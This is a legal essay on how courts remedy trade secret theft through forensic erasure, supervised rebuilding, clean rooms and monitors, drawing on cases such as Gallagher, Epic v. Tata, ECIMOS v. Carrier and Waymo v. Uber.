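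Guilford also barred Merz from selling Xeomin for cosmetic use for ten months, and restricted its sales of Xeomin for medical use and of dermal fillers, another anti-wrinkle product. Merz (2012) stated that it could ask him to lift the sales limits once it had satisfied the "examination and remediation process". This gave Merz a strong reason to finish the work, especially as its lawyer had said that a twelve-month ban on Xeomin would put the company out of business.

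Later that year Guilford granted Merz's motion to change the injunction. BioCentury's *Allergan, Merz neurology news* (2012) reported that the limits on fillers and medical sales ended on 1 November, about two months early. Guilford may well have been satisfied with the clean-up by then, but he kept the cosmetic ban in place until 9 January 2013 (Allergan, 2012).

Merz also had to report to the court on its internal measures every six months for a year and a half, according to a second article by Sacopulos (2012). It filed its second report on the compliance programme in March 2013. Guilford cited that report when he closed the case two months later (*Allergan Inc v. Merz Pharmaceuticals LLC et al*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2013).

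A specialist's report at the end of such a process can support the claim that identified documents are gone from the computers and files searched, but not from a private drive that its owner withheld. Deleting files also doesn't remove what sales representatives remember, such as which doctors buy the most Botox. The sales ban partly addressed this, because for the months it lasted Merz's staff could not use what they remembered of the customer list to sell Xeomin for cosmetic treatment. According to the Sedona Conference, the court based the length of the ban on Allergan's own forecast of how long Merz would have needed to enter the market fairly.

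### Erasure before trial in Gallagher

Guilford acted after a nine-day trial, but in *Arthur J Gallagher Services (UK) Ltd And Ors v Alexandre Skriptchenko* (2016), Mrs Justice Slade of the High Court of Justice ordered files erased before any trial. Gallagher, an insurance broker, had sued a former employee, Alexandre Skriptchenko, and his new employer, Portsoken. The defendants admitted that Skriptchenko had taken a client list and that Portsoken had used it to approach more than 300 of Gallagher's clients.

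In July 2015 the two defendants agreed to let Gallagher's forensic expert inspect their devices and systems. Skriptchenko also agreed to cooperate in deleting Gallagher's information from his devices and to give a sworn statement of what he had taken and how he had used it. Nobody accused them of breaking this agreement. But the roughly 4,000 documents they disclosed over the next few months showed that the problem was larger than the one the parties had designed the first search around. More people were involved, and the defendants had also used information from a second part of Gallagher's business, which sold insurance to recruitment consultants.

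Gallagher added the other people to the case and asked the court to have their devices imaged, searched and cleared. The defendants objected that they had obeyed the first order, that there was no evidence of misuse since then, and that the cost was out of proportion to Portsoken's small profits. They also said that no English court had ordered destruction before trial. Neither side's barrister could find a case where one had.

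An English judge deciding whether to order a party to take positive steps before trial mainly considers which decision would cause less injustice if it later proved wrong. Slade felt "a high degree of assurance" that Gallagher would win. The defendants had admitted some misuse in their draft defence, and their emails showed that they knew it was wrong. In one email, a Portsoken director suggested leaving some statistics out of a formal presentation, because using them would breach confidentiality, and instead showing them to interested parties on a "nudge nudge wink wink basis".

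Slade considered simply telling the defendants to find and delete the material themselves. She decided that she could not trust them to do so, given the subterfuge in their emails, and noted that they might also keep material by accident. She therefore approved this procedure:

1. The defendants deliver their computers and devices to an outside expert whom they appoint.
2. The expert images the devices, where nobody has already done so, and keeps a copy of the images.
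3. The expert searches the devices using a set of search terms, lists whatever seems to fall within the order, and shows the list to the defendants.
4. If the defendants agree that an item contains or uses Gallagher's confidential information, the expert deletes it irretrievably from their devices.
5. If they disagree but the expert still thinks the item is covered, the expert removes it anyway. The defendants cannot use it until trial unless they persuade the court or an agreed arbitrator that it is theirs.
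6. The defendants get their devices back.

The copy kept at the second step protects both sides. The court can restore any of Portsoken's own documents that the expert deletes by mistake, and Gallagher does not lose evidence it needs for trial. But the expert still holds a complete set of everything erased, and when the case ends, somebody will have to destroy that set or decide who keeps it.

Gallagher had wanted its own expert to do the work, but dropped the request during the hearing because it could have exposed Portsoken's confidential information to a competitor. It is slightly odd that the search is carried out by an expert hired by defendants the judge did not trust. This is still much safer than letting the defendants do it themselves, because the expert can remove a file over their objection. But Gallagher does not see the disputed items, so it cannot easily tell whether the expert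 has judged them correctly.

The search terms were also still in dispute when Slade gave judgment, and she urged the parties to agree on them. Gallagher wanted terms that would catch documents derived from its information as well as those that mentioned it by name. One Portsoken email described its rates as "designed to take on/be cheaper than" those of the Gallagher business, and a table of those rates could draw heavily on Gallagher's prices without containing Gallagher's name. The expert's final report could therefore support a claim that listed items were no longer on listed devices, after a search for particular terms, but it could not show that Portsoken had stopped using the prices.

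English judges still order imaging after hearing both sides, as in the High Court of Justice's *Darchem Engineering Limited v Andrew Richardson* (2025).

### A narrower order in Covetrus v. Taffere

Aman Taffere refused to return his laptop when he left Covetrus, a veterinary supply company. He also told its human resources department that he had hundreds of screenshots of confidential information, which he threatened to disclose. In September 2025 Lance Walker, a federal judge in Maine, ordered him to return the laptop, leave Covetrus's information alone, and state under oath where he had put any copies. Taffere replied that the copies were on his iPhone and in his Gmail account.

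Taffere did not say what the screenshots showed. Walker thought he had probably avoided looking at them because the September order forbade him to access them. That ban made a proper inventory difficult, though the same order required an account of the files.

Covetrus then asked for a forensic examiner to image the whole phone and email account and purge its information from both. In *Covetrus Inc. v. Aman Taffere*, decided that December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, Walker refused the imaging but granted the purge. He wrote that copying everything would be disproportionate, at least when the defendant has openly admitted having the files and "has not engaged in subterfuge". Slade had cited subterfuge to justify imaging and searching all the devices in Gallagher. Walker still saw no reason to let Taffere keep the screenshots until trial, because Taffere had promised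 in his contract to give up such material and might release it rashly or by accident.

The examiner would start with screenshots and similar image captures from March to June 2025, the months Taffere had described. The examiner would then use those images to search for similar ones from March 2024, when he joined Covetrus, up to the day of the examination. The examiner would save copies for Covetrus to use as evidence and delete the originals from the phone and account. Covetrus could then request a sworn declaration describing the work. Covetrus would pay the examiner, but could ask the court to make Taffere cover the cost at the end of the case.

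This is a sensible way to handle a personal phone, but it makes the result harder to check. In Gallagher the expert keeps a full image, so someone can later look for files that the first search missed. Here there would be no such image, so nobody could repeat the search on the phone as it was before the purge. Walker excluded video files after Taffere swore that his recordings of conversations had captured only sound. Taffere had also turned some screenshots into PDFs to use as court exhibits, and an examiner told to look for image captures might not count those. The declaration could support a claim that the examiner had removed the screenshots found on one phone and in one email account, but it would not cover a cloud backup of the phone, which Walker did not include in the search.

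### Copies that the search does not reach

In OmniGen v. Wang, an Oregon case, the order was much wider in scope, but the defendants did not cooperate. OmniGen, which made feed additives for dairy cows, accused one of its scientists, Yongqiang Wang, of using its secrets to set up rival businesses, including a Chinese company called Mirigen, with help from his wife, Yan Zheng.

In May 2016 Judge Michael McShane of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ordered the couple to account for the location of all OmniGen's confidential material, return every copy, and notify everyone they had given it to. The order, *OmniGen Research, LLC et al v. Wang et al* (2016), also required them to hand over all their electronic media immediately so that OmniGen could check that nothing remained, and to report on their compliance within 30 days. These terms covered nearly every place a copy might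 be. McShane described the results a year later in *OmniGen Research, LLC et al v. Wang et al* (2017).

| Device or account | What happened | What OmniGen could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's laptop | Wang took it to China four days after the order. By the time OmniGen received it in June, he had deleted more than 4,000 files. | The contents of about 53 files that its examiners could not recover |
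| Family desktop computer | Zheng gave it to a charity shop nine days after the order. | Anything about its contents |
| Zheng's email on an iPad | Messages that were visible offline disappeared when the examiners connected the iPad to the internet. | What some of the attachments contained |
| Wang's Mirigen email account | Wang said he had created it only to send OmniGen documents it had requested, but it existed before OmniGen's first formal request. | Whether he had used it for anything else |

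The couple said they had bought the desktop for their son, who was three at the time. McShane did not believe them and entered a default judgment because they had destroyed so much evidence.

The iPad shows how synchronisation complicates a search. It held copies of emails from an online account, but someone had deleted those emails from the account in the previous three days, so the iPad lost its copies when it reconnected. The examiners knew about the emails only because they had first looked at the iPad offline. Synchronisation can also undo an erasure. If an examiner clears a folder on a laptop but leaves the copy in the cloud, the service may restore the folder or send it to another device. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho (2025) described a company president who synchronised folders of engineering and pricing information from his work laptop to his personal iCloud account.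 He also had a personal OneDrive account that could pass work files to his other devices. An examiner can clear accounts like these if the order includes them. In Free Country v. Drennen, a neutral forensic examiner followed a step-by-step protocol to work through the defendant's Dropbox account as well as his devices.

Deleted files can also remain in backups. Many companies overwrite old backups on a schedule, so the files eventually disappear from those too. Cundiff and colleagues suggest that the parties decide whether to search the backups or wait for them to be overwritten. However, a company in a lawsuit may have to stop overwriting backups to preserve evidence. Until it resumes, the files are still there, and someone who restores a crashed computer from a backup may accidentally bring them back.

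No search can remove what people remember or have already passed on. Wang had presented OmniGen's slides as his own at a Chinese conference attended by more than a thousand people. In November 2017 McShane awarded OmniGen about $2.8 million, plus nearly $990,000 in legal fees, and made the couple transfer their Chinese patent rights, according to a law professor's summary, *OmniGen Research, LLC v. Wang* (2017). The permanent injunction also required forensic remediation and barred them from using OmniGen's confidential information anywhere in the world. But McShane refused to bar them from particular kinds of animal feed business, because that would restrain trade too much and make it harder for them to earn what they owed. Wang could therefore keep working in the field with what he remembered, as long as he did not use OmniGen's secrets.

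## Monitors and supervised rebuilding: Epic v. Tata, Bridgetree v. Red F and ECIMOS v. Carrier

Erasing files comes too late if a company has already built their contents into a product, as Portsoken may have done with Gallagher's prices. This is harder to see in software, where a programmer who has read a rival's source code (the text from which a computer produces the working program) may copy some of it, imitate its database layout, or just learn which approaches fail.

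Courts sometimes ban the product. The Sedona Conference accepts this in Guideline 17 for the unusual case in which a secret has become "inextricably connected" to the way the defendant makes something, because such a defendant "cannot be relied on to unlearn or abandon the misappropriated technology". In General Electric v. Sung (1994), a Massachusetts federal court barred a defendant from making industrial-grade diamonds for seven years. General Electric had needed twenty years to develop its process, but the court set a shorter period because the industry had since advanced and an honest newcomer would now develop such a process faster. In Specialized Technology Resources v. JPS Elastomerics (2011), a Massachusetts state court went further and ordered the defendant to dismantle a plant. In a 1997 Pennsylvania case, the court permanently barred a defendant with no previous experience of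 the trade from making fudge.

These bans are easy to check, because anyone can see whether the diamonds or the fudge are being sold. But a ban also takes away whatever the defendant developed honestly, and other people may depend on the product. Judges in Wisconsin, North Carolina and Tennessee have instead let defendants keep developing competing or replacement software under supervision.

### The monitor at Tata

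Epic Systems makes medical records software for American hospitals. Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian outsourcing company, tested that software for one of Epic's customers, the health care group Kaiser Permanente. Tata also had its own hospital software, Med Mantra. According to Healthcare Dive, Epic alleged that from 2012 Tata had improperly obtained information through UserWeb, the online workspace where Epic helps customers set up its systems. Epic relied partly on a whistleblower, Philippe Guionnet, who had managed Tata's contract with Kaiser.

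In April 2016 a jury awarded Epic $940 million. Less than two weeks later, Judge William Conley barred Tata from using Epic's trade secrets and confidential information anywhere in the world for four years, as the law firm blog Crowell Trade Secrets Trends reported.

Epic soon asked for changes to the injunction, pointing out that Tata's staff had read documents on UserWeb without downloading them and had pasted passages into emails and Word files. A search for the original documents would miss these passages, so Conley extended the definition of confidential information to the documents' contents. The amended injunction also kept certain people away from Tata's health record products, including anyone who had tested Epic's software for Kaiser or directly supervised the testing.

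The injunction gave a monitor "unfettered access at any time" to Tata's work on these products. The monitor could:

- check that Tata's staff could no longer get into UserWeb or see Epic's secrets;
- look for Epic's material on Tata's servers, shared drives and other electronic storage;
- interview any employee who might know whether Tata had used the material in a competing product;
- examine Tata's software and network logs for signs that it had done so or intended to.

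The Sedona Conference describes this kind of monitoring as periodic unannounced visits to assess the development of competing products. Conley's order does not mention visits or a timetable, but the monitor was free to arrive without warning. Such a monitor is much better placed to judge continued use than a forensic examiner normally is. RealPage could not properly answer a comparison of two finished programs because the early versions of its rival's code were missing. A monitor can look at each new version as the programmers write it and ask them why they made changes.

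The monitor was still limited to Tata's own storage, so it could easily miss a document that an employee had saved on a home computer, unless the logs showed someone sending it there.

Epic and Tata could not agree on who should do the job. Epic's first choice was Samuel Rubin of the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg, who had been its expert in the lawsuit. Tata proposed Navigant Consulting and argued that Rubin would not be an objective third party. Conley appointed Rubin in November 2016 in *Epic Systems Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin). He thought Rubin's knowledge of the case and of Tata's systems would save time, and he did not believe Rubin would exploit the position to help Epic. But he barred both Rubin and the firm from acting as Epic's expert in the lawsuit from then on.

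Rubin was therefore a party's expert turned monitor. Epic paid for the work, and Conley expected Epic to direct it. Lau's recommendations for seizures would bar a consultant who had helped with the owner's investigation from serving. Using a party's expert as a monitor has some merit, because Epic would have had little reason to doubt Rubin if he cleared Med Mantra. Tata would have had more reason to doubt an accusation from him, but it could have contested the accusation before the judge.

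Tata's chief security officer had by then filed a sworn account of what the company had done to comply. Epic complained that the account showed how badly Tata had failed to investigate promptly and find out how far the information had spread. Conley thought the concern was legitimate but that the jury had already dealt with it in its damages award. He was satisfied with Tata's initial steps and left it to Rubin to confirm them.

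Rubin's findings were largely confidential. He could disclose his tasks and any evidence of a violation, but needed the judge's permission to disclose anything else about the substance or outcome of the investigation. In the final judgment of October 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin narrowed this further. Rubin could give Epic specific evidence of a violation, but had to take general evidence to the judge, who would decide whether Epic could see it. These limits protected Tata, since Epic was a competitor and could have learned a good deal from an account of how Med Mantra worked. They also mean that the lack of a published report isn't evidence that Tata's software was free of Epic's trade secrets.

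Under the judgment, the monitor's two-year term and the four-year injunction both ran from 27 April 2016. Conley appointed Rubin more than six months later, so Rubin had less than eighteen months unless the court extended the term for good cause. Epic opposed the injunction's four-year limit, but Conley kept it because he thought the information, which Tata had obtained in 2014, would have limited value by 2020.

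The appeal ruling came too late to affect any of this, because the injunction had expired almost four months earlier. Conley had reduced the damages to $420 million, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld an award of damages on 20 August 2020, according to *Trade Secrets Lessons from Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services*, a law firm's summary. A court reduced the punitive damages again in 2022, and in May 2025 the two companies returned to the Seventh Circuit to argue about interest on the award, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems, Tata Clash Over Data Theft Award Interest Accrual* (2025).

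### The clean room in Bridgetree

In Bridgetree v. Red F, the court required the defendants to use a new development team if they wanted to stay in the business, whereas a monitor watches an existing team. Teng Li had resigned from Bridgetree, a data marketing company, and joined Red F Marketing. In August 2012 a jury found that Red F and its co-defendants had misappropriated trade secrets in Bridgetree's software, including code for a "pre-mover" service, which helps advertisers reach people who are about to move.

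Bridgetree's code ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, if not millions, so its expert showed the jury examples of copying instead of comparing everything. Four portions of Red F's code contained the same comments, spelling mistakes and other oddities as Bridgetree's. Two programmers who solve the same problem may well write similar instructions, but they have no reason to misspell a comment in the same way, since comments do nothing when the program runs. Shared mistakes are therefore good evidence of copying, but their absence is much less useful for ruling it out, because a programmer can correct the spelling and keep the instructions.

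In *Bridgetree Inc. v. Red F Marketing LLC* (2013), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina gave the defendants 14 days to return Bridgetree's files and destroy everything they had made from them, and 21 days to swear that they had done so. Their lawyers could keep one copy for later proceedings. The order also covered companies and individuals in China whom the defendants employed, owned or controlled.

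The defendants could not sell any pre-mover product of their own for 90 days. After that, they could sell one only if they had built it in a clean room, a development process whose staff and inputs are screened so that the new product owes nothing to the disputed material. The terms were as follows:

1. The clean room has to be in or near Charlotte, North Carolina, and Bridgetree's lawyers must know the address.
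2. Of the defendants' staff and agents, only people who have never been exposed to Bridgetree's secrets may enter. Each must read the court's order and sign a sworn promise to obey it.
3. A "gatekeeper" checks all the materials going in. This is a neutral forensic examiner with expertise in source code, whom the two sides choose jointly or, if they can't agree, the court chooses.
4. The gatekeeper also checks all the work coming out. If any of it contains Bridgetree's secrets, the gatekeeper asks the developers to write that part again. The judge settles any dispute.
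5. Whichever defendant wants to sell the new product pays for the whole process, including the gatekeeper.

People who have never seen the secrets can't reproduce them from memory, so the rule on staff covers a risk that no file search can. Checking the developers' work gives a second chance to catch a mistake. But if Li telephoned a developer and explained how Bridgetree's software worked, the gatekeeper could detect it only from the code.

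The verdict also made the gatekeeper's job difficult. On the verdict form, the jury found that Bridgetree's secrets lay in "compilations" of source code and data, and rejected every other alleged secret. The judge explained that a compilation could mean portions of code combined to perform certain functions. The gatekeeper would therefore have to judge whether the developers had combined functions in Bridgetree's way, even though each function might be free for anyone to use. Blocking a list of forbidden lines would not be enough. In Lau's terms this is a search by substance, which explains why the order asked for someone who understood software development as well as forensics.

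For two years, the defendants also had to make every computer they had used since January 2010 available for inspection. Bridgetree needed the judge's permission for each inspection and had to show probable cause in a sworn statement, so the process was less continuous than the Sedona Conference's summary of two years of forensic review and monitoring suggests. A neutral forensic examiner, who could also be the gatekeeper, would then inspect the computers with help from two named Bridgetree technicians and report to the court within 60 days. Each side would pay half the cost, but the defendants would pay all of it if the inspection revealed a violation.

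Requiring probable cause protected the defendants from inspections based on suspicion alone, but it also made hidden misuse hard to uncover, because Bridgetree needed good evidence of a violation before it could look for more. A new product that behaved suspiciously like Bridgetree's own might have been enough, but a program that the defendants used only inside their own offices would have been much harder to notice.

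The defendants needed a clean room only if they chose to sell a pre-mover product again, and they said they had never fully operated a competing product. After the verdict, Bridgetree had petitioned to force Red F, a second company and one of the owners into bankruptcy, so all three may have struggled to pay a gatekeeper. For a small company, terms like these can have nearly the same effect as a ban.

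### Replacing Carrier's test software

Carrier makes heating and air-conditioning systems. At its plant in Collierville, Tennessee, workers connect each finished unit to one of 103 test stations, which check it for defects and store the results in a database. ECIMOS, a very small company, had supplied the test system since 1992. Carrier thought the database was clumsy, partly because it recorded a zero for every test nobody had run. In late 2011, Carrier began discussing a replacement with another developer, Amtec, without telling ECIMOS. Carrier began using the replacement in October 2015, and ECIMOS sued the same month.

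ECIMOS's work had reached Amtec indirectly. According to the appeal court's opinion in *ECIMOS, LLC v. Carrier Corp* (Boggs, 2020), Carrier's former IT manager used ECIMOS's code to create a similar table for storing test results and sent it to Amtec. A Carrier analyst testified that the table went straight into the new database but never served any function there. A developer in Amtec's position could therefore build on ECIMOS's design without having seen ECIMOS's own files. Erasing those files from Amtec's computers would not have changed the database.

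A jury found that Carrier had infringed the copyright in ECIMOS's database code, misappropriated trade secrets and broken its contract. The jury awarded ECIMOS $7.5 million, which the courts later cut to about $5.6 million. In November 2018 Judge Jon McCalla barred Carrier from using the Amtec system, but suspended the ban until Carrier had a replacement that did not infringe, because Carrier would have had to shut down its production lines without a test system. In the meantime Carrier paid ECIMOS $50 a month for each station.

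McCalla also appointed a special master to oversee the rebuilding. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *ECIMOS, LLC v. Carrier Corporation* (2020) shows how the work proceeded:

1. Carrier submitted requirements for the new system to the special master and ECIMOS for review. A requirement is a statement of something the software must be able to do.
2. A new outside developer, DSA, wrote the software and database. By February 2020 it had completed fourteen groups of requirements.
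3. Carrier's employees tested the software at DSA's premises in Pittsburgh. When they found a bug, they reported it to the special master, and ECIMOS's technical expert reviewed the report before DSA received it.
4. Carrier installed the new system one production line at a time, and the court ordered the old software impounded.
5. After the installation, the special master audited the system to check that nothing of ECIMOS's had found its way back in.

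The reviews controlled what Carrier could tell DSA, which mattered because even a description of what the software must do can reveal a secret. The jury had found secrets in ECIMOS's test procedures and in the way its software interacted with the database. If Carrier had asked for "the same test sequence as before" and described it in detail, DSA could have reproduced the secret without seeing the old code. The IT manager's table had reached Amtec in much this way. ECIMOS was well placed to spot such a request because it knew its own software better than any special master could.

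The testing in Pittsburgh was probably the weakest point. Carrier's testers came from a company that had run ECIMOS's system for years, and a tester talking with a DSA programmer could reveal more than was in an approved bug report.

The replacement took far longer than anyone seems to have intended:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | McCalla issues the injunction and suspends it |
| February 2020 | DSA completes the planned development |
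| 22 June to 27 July 2020 | Period for testing, which Carrier starts late and does not finish |
| 3 August 2020 | Date for installation to begin |
| 17 August 2020 | Deadline for installation, with four production lines still on the old system |
| 24 August 2020 | New date for impounding the last of the old software |
| 18 October 2021 | The special master's report on the second audit reaches the court |
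| 5 November 2021 | McCalla ends the supervision |

Carrier blamed the delay on the pandemic and the time ECIMOS took to do its reviews. McCalla blamed Carrier, which had sent no employees to Pittsburgh on several occasions during the testing period and had not anticipated that a key component of the test stations would not work with the new software. ECIMOS's expert, who also had a day job, had been available to review bug reports from seven in the morning until eleven at night. McCalla accepted that the clean room procedure caused some delay but considered it necessary.

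The monthly fee gave Carrier little reason to hurry. It was $50 for each of 103 stations, or $5,150 in total, while the plant brought in about $247.5 million a month in its busy season. McCalla had threatened a penalty of $500,000 for the first week after the deadline, rising by $250,000 each week. After Carrier objected, he changed this to a flat $250,000 a week, payable to the court. That was far more than the fee, but only about 0.4 per cent of the plant's weekly revenue. A court that lets a defendant keep using the old product during a rebuild needs to set a fixed timetable and apply similar financial pressure from the start.

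ECIMOS argued on appeal that Carrier's slowness showed bad faith and that the ban should take effect at once. Carrier replied that ECIMOS had delayed the work with frivolous objections. Four days after McCalla's decision on the penalty, Boggs upheld the suspension and left the supervision to McCalla.

Boggs also refused ECIMOS's request to apply trademark law's "safe distance" rule to Carrier's new software. Under that rule, a court can forbid a proven infringer from using a name that anyone else would be free to use. The rule exists to stop customers confusing two brands, and Boggs reasoned that this danger is much less apparent with copyright in software. Carrier's new software could therefore resemble ECIMOS's as long as it did not use anything protected. This is fair to Carrier, since any two programs that test air conditioners will have a good deal in common. But it also means that a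 reviewer can't judge the new program only by its similarity to the old one, and has to look at where it came from.

The second audit found that nobody had introduced ECIMOS's protected material since the new system was finished, and that Carrier was still using DSA's software. Neither side objected within the 14 days allowed. In *ECIMOS, LLC v. Carrier Corporation* (2021), McCalla of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee adopted the report and ruled that no further inspections or restrictions were necessary. ECIMOS had fought hard until then, so its failure to object is fairly good evidence that the rebuild had worked. However, the audit's finding covers only what happened after completion, so confidence in the original code depends on the earlier reviews. It also concerns only one plant, and would not reveal a copy of the results table left in an old email at Amtec.

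### Cost, intrusion and the refusal in Pyro Spectaculars

Supervision on this scale burdens everyone involved. By August 2020 the special master in ECIMOS had filed at least 22 reports, and McCalla held two hearings that month alone. Tata had to open its servers to its opponent's former expert, and Carrier had to show its requirements to a supplier it had been trying to replace for years.

The court in Pyro Spectaculars refused a fireworks company's request for a monitor when the injunction was only preliminary and the continuing exchange of evidence could still reveal a breach. The defendants in Epic, Bridgetree and ECIMOS could not oppose a monitor on those grounds, because juries had already found against them and the ordinary exchange of evidence was over. Without a monitor or a right of inspection, the trade secret owners would have had to rely on sworn statements and whatever they could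 learn from the market.

The reasoning in Pyro Spectaculars is sound for a defendant who preserves evidence and answers questions honestly, but less convincing when the defendant appears to do neither. In RealPage, for example, Bean kept deleting files after the judge ordered an examination. A monitor might have caught this earlier, though a prompt forensic image would have done so for much less money.

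The Sedona Conference lists several cheaper ways to check compliance after an injunction. In Bayer v. Roche (1999), a California federal court required a defendant to answer questions under oath on two later occasions. In Syntex v. Tsuetaki (1983), the Seventh Circuit set up a procedure for a court-appointed patent expert to advise whether chemical compounds the defendant proposed to make would violate the injunction. A court can also have an expert inspect a rival's software without supervising its development, as in Waymo v. Uber. More intrusively, a New York federal court in PLC Trenching v. Newton (2012) let the owner carry out inspections itself, with or without notice and at the defendants' expense, because they had wilfully violated an earlier injunction.

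A broader ban can sometimes reduce the need for supervision. In W.L. Gore v. Wu (2006), a Delaware court did not trust the defendant, who had destroyed evidence and disobeyed court orders, but it refused to order regular compliance meetings, calling them "unduly burdensome and intrusive". Instead, it barred him for ten years from working on the polymers he had worked on at Gore, so it did not need to find out whether he was using Gore's secrets in that work. Such a ban also stops a defendant from using skills and ideas that never belonged to the owner. A clean room avoids that unfairness, but only for a company that can afford to build one and find enough people who have never seen the secrets.

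## Inspecting a rival's software: Waymo v. Uber

A court that supervises a rebuild can monitor the new program as it is developed, but in Waymo v. Uber the disputed product already existed, so investigators had to work backwards from Uber's devices, designs and code.

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company under the same parent, Alphabet, in December 2016. Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's leading engineers, left in January 2016, shortly after downloading more than 14,000 confidential files, including some about LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Uber bought his new company, Otto, in August 2016 for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

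Google discovered the downloads only around October, after so many staff had left to join Levandowski that it began an investigation. In December a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email about Otto. The attached drawings showed a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history that May in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017).

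### Stroz Friedberg's review before the sale

Uber and Otto expected trouble with Google, so in March 2016 their law firms hired Stroz Friedberg, the forensic firm that later supplied the monitor for Tata, to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept Google's confidential information. The law firms supervised the investigation, both of their clients were parties to the planned sale, and Google had no part in it. Stroz was therefore closer to a party's expert than to a neutral forensic examiner, although its *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) calls the investigation independent.

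Stroz preserved 28 devices and 25 cloud accounts and other online stores, and processed more than 1.5 million files. To check for missing devices, it compared the serial numbers in the computers' USB records with those of the drives the five employees had handed in. This check could not detect a drive that someone had connected only to a Google work laptop, because Stroz did not have those laptops.

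Stroz found about 50,000 Google work emails on Levandowski's personal laptop. Levandowski had first said that he did not synchronise his Google email with the laptop, and Stroz found it hard to believe that he had not known how much he had kept. Stroz also identified about 347 files of Google material, including confidential presentations, component diagrams and software, that were last opened between September 2015 and March 2016.

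Google's own records covered a different part of the story, and neither investigation had the other's evidence at first:

| Date | Google's records | Stroz's examination of Levandowski's devices |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | He downloads more than 14,000 files to his work laptop | – |
| 14 December 2015 | He connects a portable storage device to that laptop for about eight hours | About 24,000 files and folders move from a desktop folder called "chauffeur-svn" to the trash |
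| 18 December 2015 | He wipes the work laptop by installing a new operating system | – |
| 22 December 2015 | – | Someone uses his personal laptop to erase a USB drive |
| 4 and 11 January 2016 | He exports six more documents to a personal device | – |
| 26 January 2016 | – | Someone uses his personal laptop to erase another USB drive |
| 9 February 2016 | – | About 20,000 items move to the trash |
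| 22 March 2016 | – | He tries to empty the trash while at Stroz's office |

Chauffeur was Google's name for the car project, and SVN was the password-protected store from which Levandowski had downloaded the files. Stroz thought the deletions of 14 December might be an honest attempt by Levandowski to clear Google's material from his laptop before he left. That was reasonable when Stroz finished its report in August 2016, because Google had not yet found the downloads. The deletions look much more suspicious alongside Google's records. The folder may well have held the downloaded files, although the numbers do not match.

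Levandowski also told Stroz about five disks that he said no longer existed. He had found them in a storage unit in a closet while gathering devices for the review. They held source code, laser files and other design documents for Google's cars. He told Uber executives about the disks on 11 March. By his account, one executive told him to keep them, while the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Levandowski said he then took them to a shredding company in Oakland, paid cash, watched the machine destroy them and left without a receipt.

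Stroz sent investigators to the company, Shred Works, in April. Nobody there recognised a photograph of Levandowski. The staff wrote a receipt for every job, but the manager could find none from that March with his signature. She found one for five disks, paid for in cash on 14 March, but the signature was illegible and Stroz could not connect it to him.

A receipt listing serial numbers might have shown whether the right disks went into the shredder, but not what was on them. Levandowski said he had copied the software onto the disks from his personal laptop, so shredding them would not have destroyed the only copy.

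Stroz Friedberg found about 176,800 source code files across the five employees' devices and accounts, but it could not tell which, if any, belonged to Google. Nearly all of them came from one engineer who had since worked on robotic parking. Stroz suggested that the employees or an outside expert could sort the files, or that someone could remove all of them. Google could have supplied hash values to identify exact copies, but it did not know about the review.

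Stroz found no evidence that Levandowski had passed Google's material to Otto or anyone else. Uber's lawyers received the report before the purchase, but Uber said neither its board nor Kalanick did, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Key Filing Made in Fight Between Alphabet, Uber*.

### The order to return 14,000 files

Uber and Levandowski tried to keep the report from Waymo by claiming legal privilege, so Alsup had to rule on an injunction in May 2017 without it. Levandowski also refused to answer most questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

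Uber's main argument was that keyword searches of its servers had found none of the 14,000 files. Alsup thought Levandowski had an obvious way around such a search, since he could have kept the files on his own devices, consulted them at home and brought only the ideas to work. Alsup wrote that this kind of misuse "might be virtually untraceable". Uber could find no document showing that it had kept Levandowski away from its LiDAR designs, let alone set up anything like a clean room.

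Alsup ordered Uber to use all its authority over its staff and contractors to get the files returned by 31 May, along with every copy, excerpt and summary. Uber also had to:

- remove Levandowski from all work on LiDAR;
- give a sworn account, by 23 June, of everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files, and of everyone who had held each copy;
- list every communication in which Levandowski had mentioned LiDAR to its staff, suppliers or consultants;
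- let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect all its current LiDAR work, including source code, circuit diagrams, notes and emails.

A special master would check compliance and could visit Uber's offices. Alsup wrote the order well in two respects. It covered everything Levandowski had downloaded and kept, whether or not it was secret, so the search for the files could start before anyone settled that question. It also required Uber to interview its staff and to "do more than query servers with term searches".

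In January 2018 Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the results in his *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018). Uber had searched its own systems extensively and let Waymo inspect its facilities and LiDAR designs eleven times. Uber argued that Waymo had searched its servers and devices and found no misappropriated secrets. Alsup replied that the secrets could easily have been on the five disks or on two personal laptops that Levandowski had used for work.

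No independent examiner had inspected those laptops for the lawsuit. Uber had demanded them in April 2017, but Levandowski refused, and Uber later gave this as one reason for firing him. His personal lawyers then ran search terms on his computers and passed on the results, which contained none of the downloaded files, but did not tell Uber how they had searched. Alsup warned that Uber would have to prove the lawyers had searched the right laptops before it could rely on the results at trial.

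Some of the downloaded files were found at Stroz, in its report and exhibits and in a database of material it had extracted from Levandowski's devices. Stroz had sent a copy of that database to Levandowski's lawyer in April 2017. Uber's law firm also held some material from Levandowski, whom it had previously represented in a separate dispute with Google. The investigation was meant to keep Google's files away from Uber, but it had created new copies that someone would have to track down.

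In June 2017, Uber wrote to Stroz, telling the firm to give Waymo anything that might have come from Google. Uber added that it probably had no contractual power to insist, because Stroz had a separate agreement with Levandowski, and Alsup accepted this. Such an agreement may be the only way to persuade a reluctant engineer to hand over his devices, but it can later prevent the company paying the examiner from recovering the files.

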